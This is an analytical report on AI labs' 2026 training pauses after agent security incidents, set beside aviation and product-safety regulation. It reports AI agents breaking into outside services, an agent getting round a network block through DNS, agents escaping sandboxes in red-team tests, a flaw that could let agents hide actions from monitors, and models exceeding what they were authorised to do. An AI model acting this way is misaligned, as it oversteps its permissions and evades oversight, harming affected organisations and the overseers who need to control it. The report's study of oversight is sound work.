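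In August OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that they had paused some training, and some in the industry credited the letter. But the break-ins had prompted the letter, and they could have prompted the pauses without it. Members of Congress were also working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office website, and both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares. What each company stopped, and what it required before restarting, can help distinguish the effects of these pressures.

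### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

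For two weeks, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The hold on its largest planned run lasted longer, and OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026).

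OpenAI's other reason for slowing down was that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. On 7 August OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and much of the work on the model stopped until staff could move it to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier lab had agreed to slow one of its own models because of its hacking abilities.

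OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers two days later, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. That was 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the warning, so outsiders cannot tell how long the threshold delayed Astra. The break-in may also have made OpenAI apply the threshold more strictly.

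### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but the network blocked the request. The agent then reached the chatbot through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers. It sent a test question about France and 18 requests for help, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

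Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that a person soon began reviewing the alert, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving its most serious alerts may not have applied, because the monitor did not rate every such incident as severely as the company expected. Also, when an agent had not found the information it was looking for, staff had sometimes assumed that it had failed to get out.

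OpenAI stopped a run in which an agent had bypassed internet restrictions, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). It would resume only after confirming the repair and running more simulated attacks on its own systems. It also decided not to train the model involved further, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

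OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of agents try to escape their sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them get out, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This was more careful than its response in early July, when it made a quick repair and restarted.

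OpenAI decided for itself when it had met the conditions for restarting. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research said an earlier review had found several more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

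OpenAI also shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, before any customer had used it. It did so because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. But shelving a release does not necessarily slow development. Mills reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only, which would leave the risks inside the labs in place.

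### Pauses at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after disclosing three incidents in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also briefly stopped its own tests and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the sets of tasks and tools in which a model practises, for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

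ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says Anthropic was lifting the pause on outside tests, under new rules for the testers. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*, the company had not said when the pause would end.

In April, almost four months before it disclosed the incidents, Anthropic started moving about 150 product engineers to security work, which took priority over research where necessary. These precautions did not prevent the break-ins. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had found no sign of such serious misbehaviour in its pre-release checks. It has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution to test whether a model will break the rules.

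Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Some weeks earlier, Meta had disclosed that a model under development had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the test. No public evidence shows that this incident caused the delay.

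| What the company stopped | Trigger | Length | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face break-in and evidence about Astra | Two weeks | After |
| OpenAI: work on Astra without stronger controls | Possible Critical hacking ability | Varied by task | Before any known harm from Astra |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent reached the internet | 11 days | After a breach with no reported damage |
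| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed internal tests | No new date announced | Before |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests and risky training environments | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks, longer for some | After |
| Meta: release of Muse | Safety and security concerns | Not disclosed | Unclear |

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure. Its two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year, while the new monitoring adds overhead of about 20% all year. If both affected the same work, the monitoring would use about three times as much computing in a year as the pauses freed, and OpenAI could have used the freed chips for something else. But a pause can also delay a product, and the lost sales could easily cost more than the computing.

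A lab also loses less ground by pausing if its rivals pause too. A lab with a three-month lead loses 15% of it in a two-week pause if its rivals keep working, and none if they all stop. OpenAI and Anthropic paused different kinds of work at around the same time, so each probably lost less ground than it would have by pausing alone, although they are not known to have coordinated.

Both companies could soon have reason to hurry again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that companies needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify, rather than case-by-case decisions.

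### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers agree on limits before their models reach them. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its log-perplexity is

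L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

A lower L means better predictions, and e^(−L) is a kind of average of the probabilities. OpenAI's scores come from a fixed sample of its own code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as the scores fell. The middle column below assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
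|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in ability, and Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more new abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70 and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI could bring a rush of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. Under his proposal, developers would not cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to software that reads a model's written reasoning.

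Pachocki does not define the milestone or say how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that labs divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores may not be comparable. A shared test text could partly solve this problem, as long as no lab had trained on it.

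Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that perplexity misses everything a model learns after pre-training. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, but scored little better. A limit on perplexity alone would not have slowed that progress. Pachocki also proposes using other measurements. A limit on computing power would miss a different kind of progress, because labs keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

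The leading lab would lose the most under the proposal, because it would have to wait at the limit while others caught up. OpenAI has published its scores, which is some evidence that it is sincere, since competitors can use them to see where it stands. But no other lab has published comparable scores, so outsiders cannot tell which company would have to stop first.

### How aviation learned to act before a crash

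Airlines have a system for acting together on early warnings, although they built much of it after disasters. In December 1974, a TWA flight descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

Two years later the FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA runs the system so that the FAA, which can punish pilots, does not see their names.

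Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. The board can investigate an airline accident without the airline's permission, and courts cannot admit its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. METR and Redwood, by contrast, needed OpenAI's invitation to study the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI set the limits of their review.

Airlines must also run safety management systems, which are procedures for finding dangers, judging the risk, making changes and checking that they worked. The FAA gave them until 2018 to comply and extended the requirement to aircraft makers in 2024. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, similarly proposes that AI developers should have to document why a large reinforcement-learning run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI describes a full safety case,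 of the kind used in aviation, as an aspiration.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an industry-wide programme begun in the late 1990s, brought together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. It was a response to several fatal crashes and to fast-growing air traffic, which could be expected to lead to a major crash somewhere in the world about once a week unless the accident rate fell. The team studied the main causes of fatal accidents, chose the most promising remedies and tracked whether its members adopted them. It aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

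The programme itself gives part of the credit to new aircraft and regulations. A rough calculation suggests how much might have happened anyway. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a flight had been halving about every ten years since the late 1960s. If the US risk would also have halved without the programme, it would have been at 50% of its starting level in 2008 instead of the actual 17%. The additional fall was

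1 − 0.17/0.50 = 66%

This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of what the programme achieved. Cockpit systems that warn pilots about high ground were spreading at the same time, partly because regulators required them. Fatal crashes are also so rare in the United States that one more or one fewer can change the rate considerably.

Good reporting does not guarantee that anyone will act. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the FAA already had data showing that planes and helicopters had come dangerously close there 85 times in a little over three years.

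### Limits on Boeing's production

The FAA can also slow a manufacturer directly. After the door plug blew out in January 2024, it capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. Boeing had hoped to reach 50 a month, so the cap could have reduced its output by up to 144 aircraft a year.

A production limit differs from a fine because it reduces what a company gains by working faster. If a factory can sell every aircraft it builds, the company loses an hour of output for each hour spent checking bolts. Once the factory reaches the limit, working faster brings in no more sales, so an extra hour of checks costs little more than wages. In the spending model, the limit lowers c. A limit on AI models that applied to every lab could have a similar effect, because a lab would gain less by hurrying towards a threshold it could not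 cross.

For much of 2024 the limit had little direct effect, because Boeing was building fewer than 38 a month. The company had slowed production to fix quality problems, and a strike in the autumn stopped production for about seven weeks. Boeing did not reach 38 a month until 2025.

In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety approvals for individual aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. In October, after inspecting the factories, it raised the limit on 737 MAX production to 42 a month. The agency had made faster production conditional on better work, which it had not done after the first 737 MAX crash. It is too early to know whether Boeing will keep up the better work as output rises.

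### News coverage and damages

News reports can also make companies act sooner than their regulator requires. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, by Astvansh, Wang and Shi, covers 22 car makers in the United States between June 2009 and December 2020. It counts a recall as voluntary if the maker began it before NHTSA opened an investigation.

More news about the safety of a maker's cars led to more voluntary recalls, especially when the coverage was negative. The effect appeared only for serious defects and was weaker for makers whose cars the media had rated highly. News coverage had no effect on recalls that followed an investigation by the regulator, which fits the idea that coverage works by influencing managers' own decisions.

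Recalls also generate news, so a correlation between the two could arise because recalls cause coverage. Astvansh and colleagues addressed this by using changes in coverage that should have had no other connection to recalls, and their method works only if that assumption holds. Even so, the study suggests that some managers know about serious faults and act on them only when the public is paying attention. News coverage can help only with faults that journalists have heard about.

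Damages usually come much later. More than six years after the crash, the Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. If managers discount future costs by 10% a year, paying $243 million in six years is equivalent to paying about $137 million today. If they also think they have a 10% chance of losing the case, the expected cost is less than $14 million. In those six years, a firm that updates its software every few weeks could release more than 100 versions.

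Insurance can make companies pay some of this cost before an accident, because insurers charge premiums in advance and can charge careless companies more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and that public buyers require AI companies to have explicit cover for these risks.

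### Audits and embedded evaluators

Brundage and colleagues mainly propose that independent experts use confidential information to check AI companies' safety claims. They define four levels of assurance, and the best audits at the start of 2026 reached only the lowest, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, auditors would see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

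Auditors might need to see how a lab divides its computing power, read records of its safety decisions and interview staff. With that access, they could check a lab's claims about its safety spending, which outsiders can now only estimate. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They want some checks to run continuously, because even a good audit can go out of date within days if the lab changes its model.

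AI companies have so far promised more oversight than any US law requires. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

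OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access, but a researcher has complained that none of them could read internal messages, which suggests that their access falls short of what Brundage and colleagues propose. Emails between executives and testers could show whether a deadline influenced a decision, which a test of the finished model cannot show.

METR and Redwood's October findings are good evidence that outsiders can discover weaknesses a company has missed. The two groups could not confirm the repairs, however, and outside review still lacks that step. An auditor that could keep a training run on hold until it had checked the repair would have much more influence than one that could only publish a report. Its independence would also matter more, because the lab would gain more from choosing a lenient auditor.

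### Whether a firm can build a safety culture

Kroll and colleagues doubt that any of these measures alone can make a company safe. They argue that safety depends on people, incentives and technology working together, so it needs continual effort and repair. A company that treats safety as a one-time problem may buy a monitoring tool or publish an audit and then return to its old habits. Staff can also follow a safety procedure for its own sake, without checking whether it reduces the danger.

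OpenAI's September incident partly supports this argument. The company had installed a better monitor and written a rule for urgent alerts, but its staff still took two and a half hours to stop the run. Similarly, Boeing already had a voluntary safety management system when the door plug came off.

Airlines have deliberately changed deeply rooted habits. In December 1978 a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing gear problem. Other crew members mentioned that fuel was running low but did not insist, and the aircraft ran out and crashed, killing ten people. The NTSB recommended that airlines train captains to listen and other crew members to be more assertive. United introduced such training in 1981, and it later became standard across the industry. It changed what a junior pilot was expected to do when a captain made a mistake, though nobody can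 say exactly how many crashes it prevented.

Rules helped because they changed what happened to people who spoke up. Airlines trained and tested crews repeatedly, and the reporting system protected pilots who admitted mistakes. A frontier lab could do the same by rehearsing how to stop a training run and promoting staff who halt one for a good reason, even if their concern turns out to be mistaken.

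The two positions overlap. Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend senior safety posts, rewards for habitual critics and a thorough review after every near miss, all of which managers can introduce deliberately. They object to expecting these measures to keep working without attention. OpenAI revised its emergency procedures after the slow response in September. Unannounced drills, in which staff do not know whether an alert is real, would show whether they now stop a run within 30 minutes and still do so a year later.
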